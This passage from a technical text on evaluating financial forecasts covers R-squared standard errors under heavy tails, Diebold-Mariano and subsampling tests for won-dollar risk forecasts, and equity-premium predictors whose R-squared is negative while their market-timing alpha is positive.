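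The method assumes that the estimated R-squared is approximately normal, and its formula for the variance of the MST is correct only for normal outcomes. Neither assumption fits return forecasts well. When a forecast has almost no explanatory power, MSE and MST are nearly equal, and the standard error depends on the tiny difference between them. In the 250-day example, their correlation is 0.9975, which gives the correct standard error of 0.63 points. Estimating the correlation as 0.99 would double the standard error to 1.27 points.

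Heavy tails do more damage. With a kurtosis of 13.8, the average squared return over 250 days has a standard error of about 23% of its value, against 9% under the normal formula. If an analyst estimated the variance of the MSE from the actual squared errors but used the normal formula for the MST, the two would no longer cancel, and the standard error of R-squared would come out at about 14 points. Estimating every term from the daily losses avoids this. The formula then becomes

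$$SE = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_t (d_t - R^2\, r_t^2)^2}}{\sum_t r_t^2}, \qquad d_t = 2f_tr_t - f_t^2,$$

for R-squared against the zero forecast. Hawinkel and colleagues themselves recommend comparing two models of the same outcome through their squared errors directly, which does away with the ratio.

### Reading an interval that includes zero

The example's interval for R-squared, −1.0% to +1.5%, includes zero, but it also includes 0.25%, the value for a forecaster worth trading on, and values several times higher. It is too wide to be evidence that the forecasts lack skill. An interval's width matters more than whether it contains zero. Over 5,000 days, the same forecaster would typically have an interval of about −0.03% to +0.53%, which still includes zero but shows that the forecasts are at worst marginally less accurate than the zero forecast.

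Even an interval that lies entirely below zero is a verdict on the forecasts and not on whether returns are predictable. Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, show that a model with many inputs fits noise in its training data, which lowers its out-of-sample R-squared by an amount they can bound from the inputs alone. If that bound is $\hat{\mathcal{L}}$, the R-squared of someone who knew the true relationship is at least

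$$\frac{R^2_{OOS} + \hat{\mathcal{L}}}{1 + \hat{\mathcal{L}}}.$$

With $\hat{\mathcal{L}} = 5\%$, a model with no real signal should have an R-squared of about −5%, so an observed −2% would imply true predictability of at least 2.9%. Applied to US market returns, this correction implies that at least 20% of the variance is predictable, although the best models achieve a monthly R-squared of only 1–2%. This surprisingly large figure depends on errors that are independent and identically distributed, with a finite fourth moment. Returns with clustered volatility and a tail index near 3 meet neither condition, so the correction is more convincing as a warning about negative R-squareds than as an estimate of predictability.

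Bootstrap intervals for directional accuracy are the most reliable under heavy tails. Each day contributes 0 or 1, so the variance per day is at most 0.25, whatever the distribution of returns. The interval can still be too narrow if correct calls cluster in time, in which case resampling blocks of consecutive days helps.

### Why overlapping intervals do not show agreement

Suppose that over 250 days a forecaster has 57% directional accuracy (95% interval 51% to 63%) and a correlation of −0.02 (95% interval −0.14 to +0.10). Under the arcsine rule, the accuracy interval corresponds to correlations between about 0.03 and 0.40, which overlaps the interval for the measured correlation. This overlap is not enough to conclude that the two measures agree within their margins of error.

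They don't. Both come from the same days, so their errors move together, and the variance of a difference is

$$\text{Var}(a - b) = \text{Var}(a) + \text{Var}(b) - 2\,\text{Cov}(a, b).$$

Under the arcsine rule, the directional accuracy implies a correlation of 0.22, which is 0.24 above the measured one. For normal data with a weak signal, these two estimates have a correlation of about 0.64, and the standard error of their difference is only about 0.07. The gap is more than three standard errors, which is strong evidence that the arcsine rule doesn't hold for these forecasts.

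The same applies to two models judged by one measure. If their forecasts have the same scale as in the example and a correlation of 0.95 with each other, R-squareds of +0.5% and −0.1% have intervals that overlap almost entirely. The standard error of the difference is only about 0.2 percentage points, however, so the gap of 0.6 points is significant. In both cases, it is better to compute the difference on every resample and look at its interval, and to check the histogram in case a single day is responsible.

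## Won-dollar risk forecasts: comparing losses when their variance may be infinite

Most studies use the Diebold-Mariano test, which Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed in 1995, to decide whether one forecaster's lower average loss is more than luck. The test assumes that the difference between the two forecasters' losses has a finite variance. Frederiksen and colleagues study what happens when it does not, and apply their results to forecasts of daily risk in the exchange rate between the South Korean won and the US dollar.

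### The Diebold-Mariano test

Let $d_t$ be the benchmark's loss minus the model's on day $t$, so that a positive value is a gain for the model. The null hypothesis is that the average of $d_t$ is zero in the long run. The test statistic is the sample average divided by its standard error,

$$DM = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat\omega^2/n}}, \qquad \hat\omega^2 = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j\hat\gamma_j,$$

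where $\hat\gamma_0$ is the variance of $d_t$, $\hat\gamma_j$ is its covariance with its own value $j$ days earlier, and the weights $w_j$ shrink towards zero as $j$ rises to the cut-off $m$. The covariances are there because a model that does badly today often does badly tomorrow too. If the statistic lies outside ±1.96, the test rejects equal accuracy at the 5% level.

In the ten-day example, B's loss differential against the zero forecast is +0.75 on the three ordinary days B got right, −1.25 on the six it got wrong and +9.75 on the crash. The average is 0.45 and the standard deviation is 3.40. If we ignore the covariances, the standard error is 1.08 and the statistic is 0.42. A's statistic is −0.50, and neither is close to significant.

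The threshold of 1.96 comes from a central limit theorem that needs a finite moment of some order above 2. If the tail index of the differential is between 1 and 2, its mean exists but its variance is infinite. Frederiksen and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on how the days depend on each other, the statistic still has a limiting distribution, but not a normal one. The few largest differentials dominate both the numerator and the denominator, however long the sample. The shape of the limit depends on the tail index, how extremes cluster in time and how they divide between gains and losses.

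Suppose a model has slightly smaller losses than the benchmark on almost every day but an enormous loss every 5,000 days or so, and the two have the same average loss in the long run. About 82% of samples of 1,000 days contain no enormous loss, and in those samples a test of equal average loss will tend to declare the model better. More data would solve the problem if there were only one kind of enormous loss, but when losses follow a power law, there is always a rarer and larger one that the sample has missed.

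For a one-sided power law with tail index $\alpha$, events rarer than once in $n$ days contribute a share $n^{-(1-1/\alpha)}$ of the mean. At an index of 1.1, that share is 53% for 1,000 days and 35% for 100,000. The standard error of the average shrinks at the same rate, so the part of the mean missing from a sample without these events stays equally large relative to the standard error.

### How often the test rejects a true null

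Frederiksen and colleagues simulate differentials with a true mean of zero, in which each day's value is half the previous day's plus a new shock. The shocks come from stable distributions, a heavy-tailed family with the normal distribution as its limiting case. Extreme shocks are equally likely to be positive or negative in one set of simulations, while 90% of them are positive in the other. Each entry below is the share of 10,000 simulated samples with skewed shocks in which a 5% test wrongly rejected a zero mean.

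| Tail index | Standard test, 1,000 days | Standard test, 100,000 days | Subsampling, 1,000 days | Subsampling, 10,000 days | Subsampling, 100,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 71% | 71% | 50% | 31% | 15% |
| 1.3 | 35% | 33% | 15% | 8% | 6% |
| 1.5 | 18% | 16% | 8% | 6% | 5% |
| 1.7 | 11% | 8% | 6% | 5% | 4% |
| 1.9 | 8% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 4% |

With symmetric shocks, the standard test rejects between 3% and 8% of the time at every index and sample size. Infinite variance alone therefore has little effect on its error rate, and the large distortions occur only when the tails are also lopsided.

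A formula in the paper shows where the distortion comes from. For independent days, if a share $q$ of the extreme differentials is positive, the average of the limiting statistic under a true null is

$$(2q-1)\,\frac{\Gamma\left(\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\right)}{\sqrt{\pi}\;\Gamma\left(1-\frac{\alpha}{2}\right)},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function. With $q = 0.9$, this is about −4.7 at an index of 1.1, −1.3 at 1.3 and −0.6 at 1.5, whereas a test statistic should average zero. The sign is negative when the extremes are positive, so most false rejections favour the side with the rare disasters, as in the example above.

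### Subsampling

The previous section showed that the bootstrap of a mean also fails when the variance is infinite, because it repeats some extreme days and leaves out others. Subsampling avoids this by using shorter stretches of the actual record, with every day in its original place. The version that Frederiksen and colleagues use works as follows:

1. Compute $T = \sum_t d_t / \sqrt{\sum_t d_t^2}$ on all $n$ days. This is nearly the Diebold-Mariano statistic without the covariances.
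2. Choose a block length $b$ of $1.5\sqrt{n}$, rounded down.
3. Compute the same statistic on every run of $b$ consecutive days. There are $n - b + 1$ of these overlapping blocks.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the block statistics as critical values.
5. Reject equal accuracy if $T$ for the whole sample lies outside them.

Dividing by the square root of the sum of squares makes the statistic comparable across sample lengths whatever the tail index, with no need to estimate it. The denominator can omit the covariances because the blocks contain the same dependence as the full sample. The method is valid in large samples whether the variance is finite or infinite, provided that the block length grows with the sample but becomes a vanishing fraction of it.

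For tail indices of 1.5 and above, the error rates in the table are at most about 8%. At 1.1, the test still rejects a true null half the time with 1,000 days, and three times as often as it should with 100,000. Short blocks are one likely reason. The statistic from a block of $b$ days can't exceed $\sqrt{b}$ in absolute value, which is 6.9 for the 47-day blocks of a 1,000-day sample. The limit of $T$ in this simulation has an average of about −8.2, because dependence between days multiplies the −4.7 by $\sqrt 3$. These blocks therefore can't reproduce even the centre of the distribution they are meant to approximate.

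If the variance is finite, the robust test seems to lose little power. In simulations with Student t shocks and a tail index of 3 or more, it detected real differences about as often as the other test, especially with 5,000 days of data.

A year of daily data is too short for the method, though. With 23-day blocks, a year would contain 228 overlapping blocks but only about 11 non-overlapping ones. The 2.5th percentile would depend on five or six blocks, which might all include the same bad week.

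### Ten methods of forecasting the won's risk

The forecasts predict Value-at-Risk at the 5% level, which the exchange rate's daily return should fall below on one day in 20. The tick loss suits such forecasts. If the return is above the forecast, the loss is 5% of the distance between them, and if it is below, the loss is 95% of that distance. With a forecast of −1%, a return of −3% gives a loss of 1.9 points and a return of +1% gives a loss of 0.1. The loss is linear in the return, so it has the same tail index as the return. Earlier research cited by Frederiksen and colleagues found that standard confidence intervals for the tail index of some emerging-market currencies include values below 2.

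Frederiksen and colleagues compare ten methods. Three take the quantile of returns over the last 125, 250 or 500 days. Four are GARCH models that differ in the assumed distribution of shocks or in the loss used to estimate them. The other three are score-driven models, which adjust the risk estimate each day based on how the last forecast performed. The model parameters are estimated on 1990–1999 and then kept fixed. The comparison covers 6,333 days from January 2000 to December 2025, excluding days with a return of exactly zero.

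The standard test, with covariances up to 20 days, rejects equal accuracy for 32 of the 45 pairs of methods. It ranks one method above all nine others: a GARCH model estimated with a Fissler-Ziegel loss, which is designed for risk forecasts. The subsampling test, with blocks of 119 days, no longer separates this model from the rolling windows:

| Rolling window compared with the best GARCH model | Diebold-Mariano statistic | $T$ | Subsampling critical values |
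|---|---|---|---|
| 125 days | 2.96 | 3.42 | −1.98 and 3.61 |
| 250 days | 3.20 | 3.98 | −2.11 and 4.89 |
| 500 days | 3.76 | 5.23 | −2.09 and 6.29 |

A positive statistic means that the rolling window had the higher average loss. Of the 24 pairs that include at least one rolling window, the standard test rejects equal accuracy for 15 and the subsampling test for one. In that one rejection, the 125-day rolling window beats one of the score-driven models. By the robust test, the best GARCH model is still more accurate than all three score-driven models.

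Frederiksen and colleagues attribute the disagreement to heavy tails. The loss differentials between the 500-day window and the best GARCH model have an estimated tail index of about 1.5. The window did worse on roughly 86% of the 1% of days (about 63) with the largest differentials. A 500-day window reacts slowly when a crisis begins, so a few days add a great deal to its total loss.

The diagnosis of heavy, lopsided tails is convincing, but it doesn't explain why the conclusion changed. With $\alpha = 1.5$ and $q = 0.86$, the formula above gives the statistic an average of about −0.55 under a true null, before adjusting for dependence. The null distribution should therefore extend further on the negative side, and false rejections should mostly make the rolling window look better than it is. But in the standard test the window looked worse. The subsampling critical values, −2.09 and +6.29,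 also extend further on the positive side, the opposite of what the formula implies.

One explanation is that the window really is less accurate. The algorithm does not subtract the overall mean from the blocks, so a real difference shifts the block statistics and the critical values in the same direction as the full-sample statistic. In theory this doesn't matter, because the full-sample statistic grows faster than the block statistics. But with an index of 1.5 and a sample 53 times as long as the block, it grows only about 3.8 times as large, so a real difference that produces a $T$ of 5.23 would shift the typical block statistic by about 1.4. Runs of months in which the window did worse probably account for much of the rest.

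Frederiksen and colleagues describe a variant that subtracts the overall mean within each block, which would remove this shift, but they compare won forecasts using the uncentred version. Until someone runs the centred version, the fair reading is that the rolling windows were probably worse and that the standard test overstates how sure we can be. Failing to reject equal accuracy is only weak evidence for it in any case. Bauer (2025), in *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts*, finds in simulations that the Diebold-Mariano test has little power against models that understate risk at the most extreme quantiles.

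### What carries over to point forecasts of returns

A quantile forecast and a point forecast produce different loss differentials, so the won's index of 1.5 doesn't transfer directly. For squared error, the previous section stated that the variance is finite if the forecasts have a fixed maximum size, but that the index can be near 1.5 if they grow with volatility. The derivation of both results starts from the differential against the zero forecast, in which the squared return cancels:

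$$d_t = r_t^2 - (r_t - f_t)^2 = 2f_tr_t - f_t^2.$$

If no forecast is larger than $F$ in absolute value, then $|d_t|$ is at most $2F|r_t| + F^2$. Its tail can't be heavier than that of the return, so if returns have an index of 3, the differential has an index of at least 3. Many models have bounded forecasts. A random forest, for example, averages returns from its training data, so it can't forecast anything beyond their range. The squared return also cancels when comparing two models with forecasts $f_t$ and $g_t$, where the differential is $2(f_t-g_t)r_t - (f_t^2-g_t^2)$.

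For forecasts that grow with volatility, write the return as $r_t = \sigma_t z_t$, where $\sigma_t$ is predictable volatility and $z_t$ is an independent shock, and let the forecast be $f_t = a\,s_t\sigma_t$, where $s_t$ is its sign and $a$ a small constant. Then

$$d_t = \sigma_t^2\,(2a\,s_tz_t - a^2).$$

The heavy-tailed factor is now $\sigma_t^2$. Frederiksen and colleagues use Breiman's lemma, under which the product of a heavy-tailed variable and an independent one with lighter tails has the same tail index as the heavy-tailed one. If volatility has a tail index of 3, $\sigma_t^2$ has an index of 1.5, and so does $d_t$.

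Because $\sigma_t$ is independent of the shock, the average of $r_t^4$ is the average of $\sigma_t^4$ times the average of $z_t^4$, and the average of $d_t^2$ is the average of $\sigma_t^4$ times a finite positive number. So as long as $z_t$ has a finite fourth moment, the variance of $d_t$ is infinite exactly when the fourth moment of returns is. The simplest volatility model gives the same result. Suppose today's variance is a constant plus 0.732 times yesterday's squared return, and the shocks are normal. Returns then have a tail index of 3, because 0.732 is the value that makes the average of $(0.732\,z^2)^{3/2}$ equal to 1. The term $f_t^2$ contains $0.732\,a^2r_{t-1}^2$, a squared return, whose index of 1.5 is too low for a finite variance.

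The tail index halves only if the heavy tails come from volatility. If they come from the shocks instead, and volatility has moderate tails, then $d_t$ has the same tail index as the shocks and the returns, by Breiman's lemma.

| Forecast and loss | Tail index of the differential when returns have an index of 3 | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded forecasts, squared error | 3 | finite |
| Proportional to heavy-tailed volatility, squared error | 1.5 | infinite |
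| Proportional to volatility, but only the shocks are heavy-tailed, squared error | 3 | finite |
| Bounded forecasts, absolute error | none, since the differential is bounded | finite |
| Proportional to heavy-tailed volatility, absolute error | 3 | finite |

The last two rows follow because a forecast of size $|f_t|$ can't change the absolute error by more than $|f_t|$. Li and Peng's estimates suggest that the S&P 500's tail index of 3.3 comes from volatility, so if forecasts are proportional to volatility, their squared-error differential would have a tail index of about 1.65.

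Empirical evidence comes from variance forecasts. For stocks, their target (the squared return or a sum of squared returns) has a tail index of about 1.5. By the same algebra, the loss differential has an index of about 1.5 if the gap between the two forecasts is bounded and about 0.75 if the gap grows with the target. Yamashita (2020), in *Three Essays on Financial Risk Management and Fat Tails*, concludes that the variance of such differentials is probably infinite, especially under squared error. Yamashita (2021), in *Forecast Comparison Tests Under Fat-Tails*, reports tail-index estimates that are mostly below 2. If the index is below 1, the mean doesn't exist either, so there is no expected loss to compare. Frederiksen and colleagues find that the standard test then rejects less than 5% of the time, so its result doesn't reveal the problem. They propose multiplying the test statistic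 by the average size of the differentials, which makes the statistic grow without limit when the mean doesn't exist.

An index of 1.5 probably distorts the test's error rate less for return forecasts than in the skewed simulation. Under the null hypothesis of equal squared error, the average of $s_tz_t$ is $a/2$, so the bracket in the formula for $d_t$ averages zero. If the bracket is also roughly symmetric, large gains and large losses are about equally common, and the standard test should reject a true null about 5% of the time. The main exception is a forecaster whose errors coincide with crashes. Its extreme differentials are nearly all losses, so a sample without a crash will tend to favour it. Capping the forecasts helps here, as it does with the bootstrap, but the cap has to be built into the forecasting rule before the returns are known.

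### Judging gains by their risk

The Diebold-Mariano statistic tests only whether the average gain differs from zero. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (Goulet Coulombe, 2026) proposes treating the loss differentials as investment returns and applying the ratios investors use to judge funds. The Sharpe ratio is the average gain divided by the standard deviation of the gains. It equals the Diebold-Mariano statistic divided by $\sqrt{n}$ when that statistic's variance estimate omits covariances between days. The Sortino ratio replaces the standard deviation with the root mean square of the negative gains, counting positive gains as zero. The Omega ratio is the sum of the positive gains divided by the absolute sum of the negative gains. Maximum drawdown is the largest fall in the cumulative gain from an earlier peak.

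Forecasts can rank differently by these ratios than by average gain over the benchmark. For US economic growth one quarter ahead, from 2007 to 2019, neural networks had a larger average gain than a survey of professional forecasters. But the professionals had a Sortino ratio of 1.80, against 1.09 for the neural networks, because they rarely did much worse than the benchmark. A third method, kernel ridge regression, had the largest average gain and a Sortino ratio of 2.85.

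If the differentials have a tail index of 1.5, their sample standard deviation grows roughly like $n^{1/6}$, so the Sharpe ratio falls by about a third each time the sample becomes ten times longer, even if the forecaster's skill stays the same. The Sortino ratio has the same problem if the losses are heavy-tailed. The Omega ratio needs only a finite mean, and Goulet Coulombe recommends it for differentials that are far from normal.

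None of them corrects for a single lucky day, as the ten-day example shows:

| Ratio | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpe | −0.16 | 0.13 |
| Sortino | −0.17 | 0.46 |
| Omega | 0.52 | 1.60 |
| Omega without the crash day | 4.80 | 0.30 |

B's Sortino ratio is 3.5 times its Sharpe ratio because the Sortino ratio ignores volatility from gains, and nearly all of B's volatility comes from its gain on the crash. Ignoring volatility from gains is reasonable for judging how painful a forecaster's record was, but it makes the Sortino ratio a poor guide to skill when the whole gain comes from one day.

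## The US equity premium: negative R-squared alongside market-timing gains

The equity premium is the return on the stock market minus the return on a safe investment such as Treasury bills. Economists have proposed dozens of variables that seemed to forecast it, from dividend yields to inflation. In 2008, Goyal and Welch tested the best-known ones on data not used for fitting, and almost all did worse than the historical mean. Goyal, Welch and Zafirov repeated the test in 2024 with 46 predictors, and most again did poorly. Yet other economists find that investors could have profited by using many of the same variables.

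The same forecasts can have a negative R-squared and a positive timing return. By the identity with forecast scale, this happens whenever the uncentred correlation $c$ is positive but less than $k/2$.

### Forty-six predictors against the historical mean

Every month, the forecaster regresses past market returns on one predictor and uses the fitted line to forecast the next month's return. The benchmark forecast is the average of past returns. Guo and Wachter (2026) redo this in *Forecast-Agnostic Portfolios* for the 46 predictors with monthly data up to 2024, starting each comparison after at least 20 years of history. The average out-of-sample R-squared is −0.62%, and even in full-sample regressions only five predictors have a t-statistic above 2 in absolute value.

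Campbell and Thompson's reply to Goyal and Welch was that a sensible investor would not use such forecasts as they stand. Risk-averse people would not hold stocks if they expected to earn less than on Treasury bills, so a negative forecast of the premium should become zero. Likewise, if a slope has the opposite sign to the one theory predicts, the forecaster should ignore it. Guo and Wachter apply the limit on negative forecasts, and also an upper limit of twice the historical mean:

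| Limits on the forecast | Mean R-squared | Median R-squared | Predictors below zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.62% | −0.25% | 30 of 46 |
| Not below zero | −0.03% | −0.06% | 25 of 46 |
| Not above twice the mean | −0.57% | −0.09% | 28 of 46 |
| Both | +0.03% | −0.01% | 23 of 46 |

A single predictor, the variance risk premium, accounts for about two thirds of the lower limit's improvement in the mean. Its R-squared rises from −19.51% to −1.00%, so the medians are more informative. The upper limit improves the median almost as much as the lower one, although no economic theory rules out a high premium. Guo and Wachter conclude that the limits help mainly by removing extreme forecasts, which are usually noise. This reduces $k$ in the identity.

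Campbell and Thompson also proposed taking the slope from a valuation model instead of estimating it. For example, if a one-point higher dividend yield means a one-point higher expected annual return, the slope for monthly returns is 1/12. Guo and Wachter do this for eight predictors, and all eight have a positive R-squared, between 0.24% and 1.19%. With estimated slopes, only three have a positive R-squared.

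### What a small R-squared is worth

Campbell and Thompson also argued that a tiny R-squared can be valuable. Suppose the excess return is $r_{t+1} = \mu + x_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}$, where $x_t$ is a predictable part with mean zero. An investor with risk aversion $\gamma$ holds the expected return divided by $\gamma$ times the variance. Someone who ignores $x_t$ earns an average excess return of $S^2/\gamma$, where $S$ is the Sharpe ratio of the market's excess return. Someone who observes $x_t$ earns

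$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{S^2 + R^2}{1 - R^2},$$

where $R^2$ is the share of variance that $x_t$ explains. For a small $R^2$, the proportional gain is about $R^2/S^2$, so the right comparison for R-squared is the squared Sharpe ratio and not 100%.

In their example, the monthly Sharpe ratio of US stocks since 1871 is 0.108, so its square, $S^2$, is about 1.2%. The smoothed earnings-price ratio has an out-of-sample R-squared of 0.43%, so using it raises the investor's average return by a factor of 0.43/1.2, or about 36%. Part of that increase compensates for extra risk, so the annual Sharpe ratio rises by only 17%, from 0.37 to about 0.44.

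The formula assumes that the investor knows the slope. Estimating the slope makes the measured R-squared lower than the true one, so a useful predictor can easily have a negative R-squared.

### A portfolio that needs no forecast

Guo and Wachter avoid the slope altogether. Their "forecast-agnostic" portfolio uses a predictor to decide whether to buy or sell the market, but never says how much the market will return. Each month, they:

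1. Subtract the predictor's average so far from its current value. The result is the provisional position in the market.
2. Reverse the position if trading on this predictor has lost money on average up to then.
3. Divide by the past volatility of the strategy's returns and multiply by 5%, so that the strategy aims for a volatility of 5% a month.
4. Limit the position to between −3 and +3 times the investor's capital.

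For example, if high dividend yields have preceded good returns, the portfolio holds the market when the yield is above its average and shorts it when the yield is below.

Each portfolio is judged by its alpha, the average return left after subtracting what it earned from its exposure to the market. Alphas are positive for 31 of the 46 predictors, although only six are individually significant. The average alpha, pooled across all predictors and months, is 0.16% a month since 1926 (t = 4.57) and 0.11% since 1946 (t = 4.40). An equally weighted combination of the portfolios has an alpha of 0.36% a month since 1926, but much of this comes from the volatile early years, when few predictors were available. Since 1946, the combination's alpha is 0.12% a month.

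The predictors rank quite differently by alpha than by R-squared. The correlation between the two measures across the 46 predictors is only 0.18, or 0.25 when R-squared uses forecasts with the lower limit. The dividend payout ratio has an R-squared of −0.52% but an alpha of 0.59% a month. One predictor based on option prices, with data only since 1990, has the highest R-squared, 4.72%, but an alpha of 0.01%.

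Goyal, Welch and Zafirov had also looked at portfolios, comparing their average returns with that of simply holding stocks, and concluded that the results weakened the case for the predictors. Guo and Wachter consider this comparison too strict, because a portfolio that is out of the market half the time takes less risk and would be expected to earn less. For an investor who already holds the market, the relevant test is whether the portfolio has a positive alpha, which means that adding it helps. They calculate that an investor with a risk aversion of 3 who chooses between stocks and bills gains the equivalent of an extra 0.13% a month by adding the combined portfolio.

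### The cost of estimating a slope

For a model with one predictor, Guo and Wachter derive a simple rule for how much R-squared estimation costs. Let the excess return be

$$r_{t+1} = \mu + b(x_t - \mu_x) + \varepsilon_{t+1},$$

where the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ and the predictor has variance $V$. A regression on $t$ months estimates $b$ with an error variance of about $\sigma^2/(tV)$. The forecast multiplies this error by the predictor's distance from its mean, whose average square is $V$. The extra squared error is therefore $\sigma^2/t$. $V$ cancels, so a useless predictor pays as much as a good one. The model and the benchmark both have to estimate the mean return, which costs each of them another $\sigma^2/t$. So

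$$E(R^2_{OS}) \approx R^2_{pop} - \frac{1}{t},$$

where $R^2_{pop}$ is the R-squared of someone who knows the true slope.

With an average of 500 months of past data, the penalty is 0.20%. The 46 predictors have an average R-squared of 0.32% in full-sample regressions, but those regressions partly fit noise. Guo and Wachter correct for this using the t-statistics and estimate a true average of 0.14%. Subtracting the penalty gives an expected out-of-sample R-squared of about −0.06%, even though the predictability is real. With only 240 months, the penalty is 0.42%.

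The rule implies that estimated forecasts are too large. Measured relative to the benchmark, $ck$ equals $R^2_{pop}$, because errors in the slope are unrelated to future returns and average out. The errors also make the forecasts bigger, so $k^2$ is $R^2_{pop} + 1/t$. With $R^2_{pop}$ at 0.14% and $1/t$ at 0.20%, the best multiplier $c/k$ is 0.14/0.34, or about 0.41, so the forecasts are about 2.4 times too large. Multiplying them by 0.41 would raise the expected R-squared from −0.06% to +0.06%. In practice the multiplier has to be estimated too. Guo and Wachter's rule of thumb is $(\tau^2-1)/\tau^2$, where $\tau$ is the slope's t-statistic, or zero if $\tau$ is between −1 and 1. A predictor with a t-statistic of 2 would keep three quarters of its slope.

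R-squared also depends on the period used to compute the historical mean. Goyal, Welch and Zafirov average returns over the period for which the predictor exists, whereas Guo and Wachter average them back to 1871. The longer average is a more accurate benchmark, so it usually lowers R-squared. For a predictor with 240 months of data, a benchmark based on 1,200 months would lower the expected R-squared by another 0.33 percentage points, from $R^2_{pop} - 0.42\%$ to $R^2_{pop} - 0.75\%$. That reduction is more than twice the estimated true predictability, so two studies that use different periods can reach opposite verdicts on the same forecasts.

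Timing returns avoid most of this penalty. If an investor's position is the estimated slope times the predictor's distance from its mean, errors in the slope make the position too large or too small but leave the average profit unchanged. Estimating the predictor's mean still reduces the profit by a fraction $\rho/(1-\rho)/t$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the predictor's values in successive months. With $\rho = 0.98$ and $t = 500$ months, the reduction is about a tenth.

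Errors in the slope make the profit more volatile, especially early on, when estimates are worst and positions therefore largest, so Guo and Wachter give each portfolio a constant risk target. On the real data, their portfolios add 0.05% a month (t = 3.61) to the market and portfolios based on estimated slopes, while the slope-based portfolios add nothing to theirs.

Guo and Wachter also simulate 46 predictors with weak predictive power and the same data lengths as the actual predictors. In the median simulation, the average R-squared is −0.22% and the average alpha is +0.11% a month. When the predictors are useless, the figures are −0.38% and about zero. R-squared hardly separates the two cases, because its 5%–95% range with predictability, −0.68% to +0.97%, contains its range without, −0.57% to −0.09%. Guo and Wachter put the power of a test based on the average alpha close to 95%. Judging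 by their percentiles, it seems nearer 85%, which is still far better than R-squared. With five times as much data, the median of the average R-squared becomes slightly positive.

### What happened after publication

Investors can no longer count on these gains. Guo and Wachter split each portfolio's returns according to the sample that the original study used:

| Period | Average alpha per month | t-statistic |
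|---|---|---|
| Before the original sample | 0.32% | 2.97 |
| During it | 0.20% | 4.86 |
| After it | 0.01% | 0.16 |

The alpha during the original samples is biased upwards, because a variable that had not predicted returns in those years would probably not have appeared in a journal. The portfolio rules use only past data, but an investor in 1930 could not have known which 46 predictors economists would later single out.

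The years before the original samples are better evidence, since researchers did not choose their predictors to fit them. Pure data mining would produce no alpha in those years, but the estimate is 0.32%. Guo and Wachter therefore think that investors read the papers and traded the gains away. The pattern also holds for predictors whose returns researchers explained as a reward for risk, which should have survived publication. The early data are thinner and markets were more volatile then, so the 0.32% is less certain than the zero alpha after publication. Even so, the evidence favours the view that the predictors once worked.

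### Timing returns and the Clark-West adjustment

If a model forecasts +3% and the market returns +1%, the squared error is 4, compared with 1 for a forecast of zero, so the model does worse than the zero forecast by R-squared. An investor who bought on the forecast still made money, and the timing return includes that gain with no penalty for the size of the forecast.

Doubling every forecast doubles the average timing return, so comparing forecasters requires a measure that does not depend on scale, such as the Sharpe ratio of the timing returns. If the sizes of forecasts and returns are unrelated, the standard deviation of the timing returns is about $k$ times the average squared return, and the Sharpe ratio per period is approximately $c$. A $c$ of 0.05 gives an annual Sharpe ratio of $0.05\sqrt{12} \approx 0.17$ on monthly data and about 0.8 on daily data. In a rising market, always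 forecasting a rise increases both $c$ and this Sharpe ratio, but alpha removes this effect.

The economists Todd Clark and Kenneth West proposed a related adjustment to the Diebold-Mariano test. If a predictor is useless, a model that estimates its slope will still have a larger squared error than the benchmark, because its forecasts contain noise. Equal squared error is therefore the wrong null hypothesis for testing whether the predictor contains information. Clark and West add the average squared gap between the two forecasts back to the loss differential. With the zero benchmark, the gap is $f_t$, and the adjusted differential is

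$$r_t^2 - (r_t - f_t)^2 + f_t^2 = 2f_tr_t.$$

This is twice the timing return, so the Clark-West test checks whether the average timing return is positive. With another benchmark $b_t$, the adjusted differential is $2(f_t - b_t)(r_t - b_t)$, the profit from trading on the difference between the model's forecast and the benchmark.

Dividing R-squared by its standard error of about $2k/\sqrt{n}$ gives a Diebold-Mariano statistic of about $\sqrt{n}\,(c - k/2)$, while the Clark-West statistic is about $\sqrt{n}\,c$ at any scale. At the optimal scale, $k = c$, the first is exactly half the second, and since t-statistics grow with the square root of the sample, showing a positive R-squared takes four times as much data as showing a correlation. For $c = 0.05$:

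| Forecast scale $k$ | R-squared | Diebold-Mariano t, 5,000 days | Clark-West t, 5,000 days | Days to show a positive R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | +0.19% | 2.7 | 3.5 | 5,600 |
| 0.05 | +0.25% | 1.8 | 3.5 | 12,500 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 | never |
| 0.20 | −2.0% | −3.5 | 3.5 | never |

The last column lists the number of days needed for an 80% chance of detection in a two-sided 5% test. For the correlation, that number is 3,100 at any scale. Halving the forecasts from their optimal scale lowers the R-squared by a quarter but makes it much easier to detect, so a forecaster who wants to show an improvement over the benchmark should shrink the forecasts below that scale.

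The forecasts in the bottom row are both significantly worse than a forecast of zero and significantly informative. A significant Clark-West result means that some scaled-down version of the forecasts would beat the benchmark, not that the forecasts as issued do, so it is consistent with a negative R-squared.

Individual predictors of the equity premium are too weak for either test to detect. With a true R-squared of 0.14%, $c$ is about 0.037, and detecting the timing return would take about 5,600 months of data, or 470 years. Showing a positive R-squared at the optimal scale would take about 1,900 years. Guo and Wachter could get a t-statistic above 4 only by pooling 46 predictors.

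### Twelve months of data and 12,000 parameters

Kelly and colleagues' work shows the most striking gap between R-squared and timing returns. They forecast the US market's monthly return from 15 variables, 14 from Goyal and Welch's list plus the previous month's return. They take sines and cosines of random combinations of these variables to create up to 12,000 new ones, called random Fourier features. Then they fit a linear regression on all the features, using only the most recent 12 months of data.

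With more parameters than observations, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the 12 months perfectly. "Ridgeless" regression picks the set with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Ridge regression adds a penalty for large coefficients, so it no longer fits perfectly.

Kelly (2025) explains in *The Virtue of Complexity* that, in theory, the coefficients become huge and R-squared falls towards minus infinity as the number of parameters approaches the number of observations. Beyond that point, many sets of coefficients fit the training data perfectly, and the regression uses the smallest. Adding parameters makes this smallest set smaller, so R-squared recovers. The expected return from market timing rises throughout, even where R-squared collapses. In terms of the identity, $k$ rises sharply and then falls, while the product $ck$ keeps growing.

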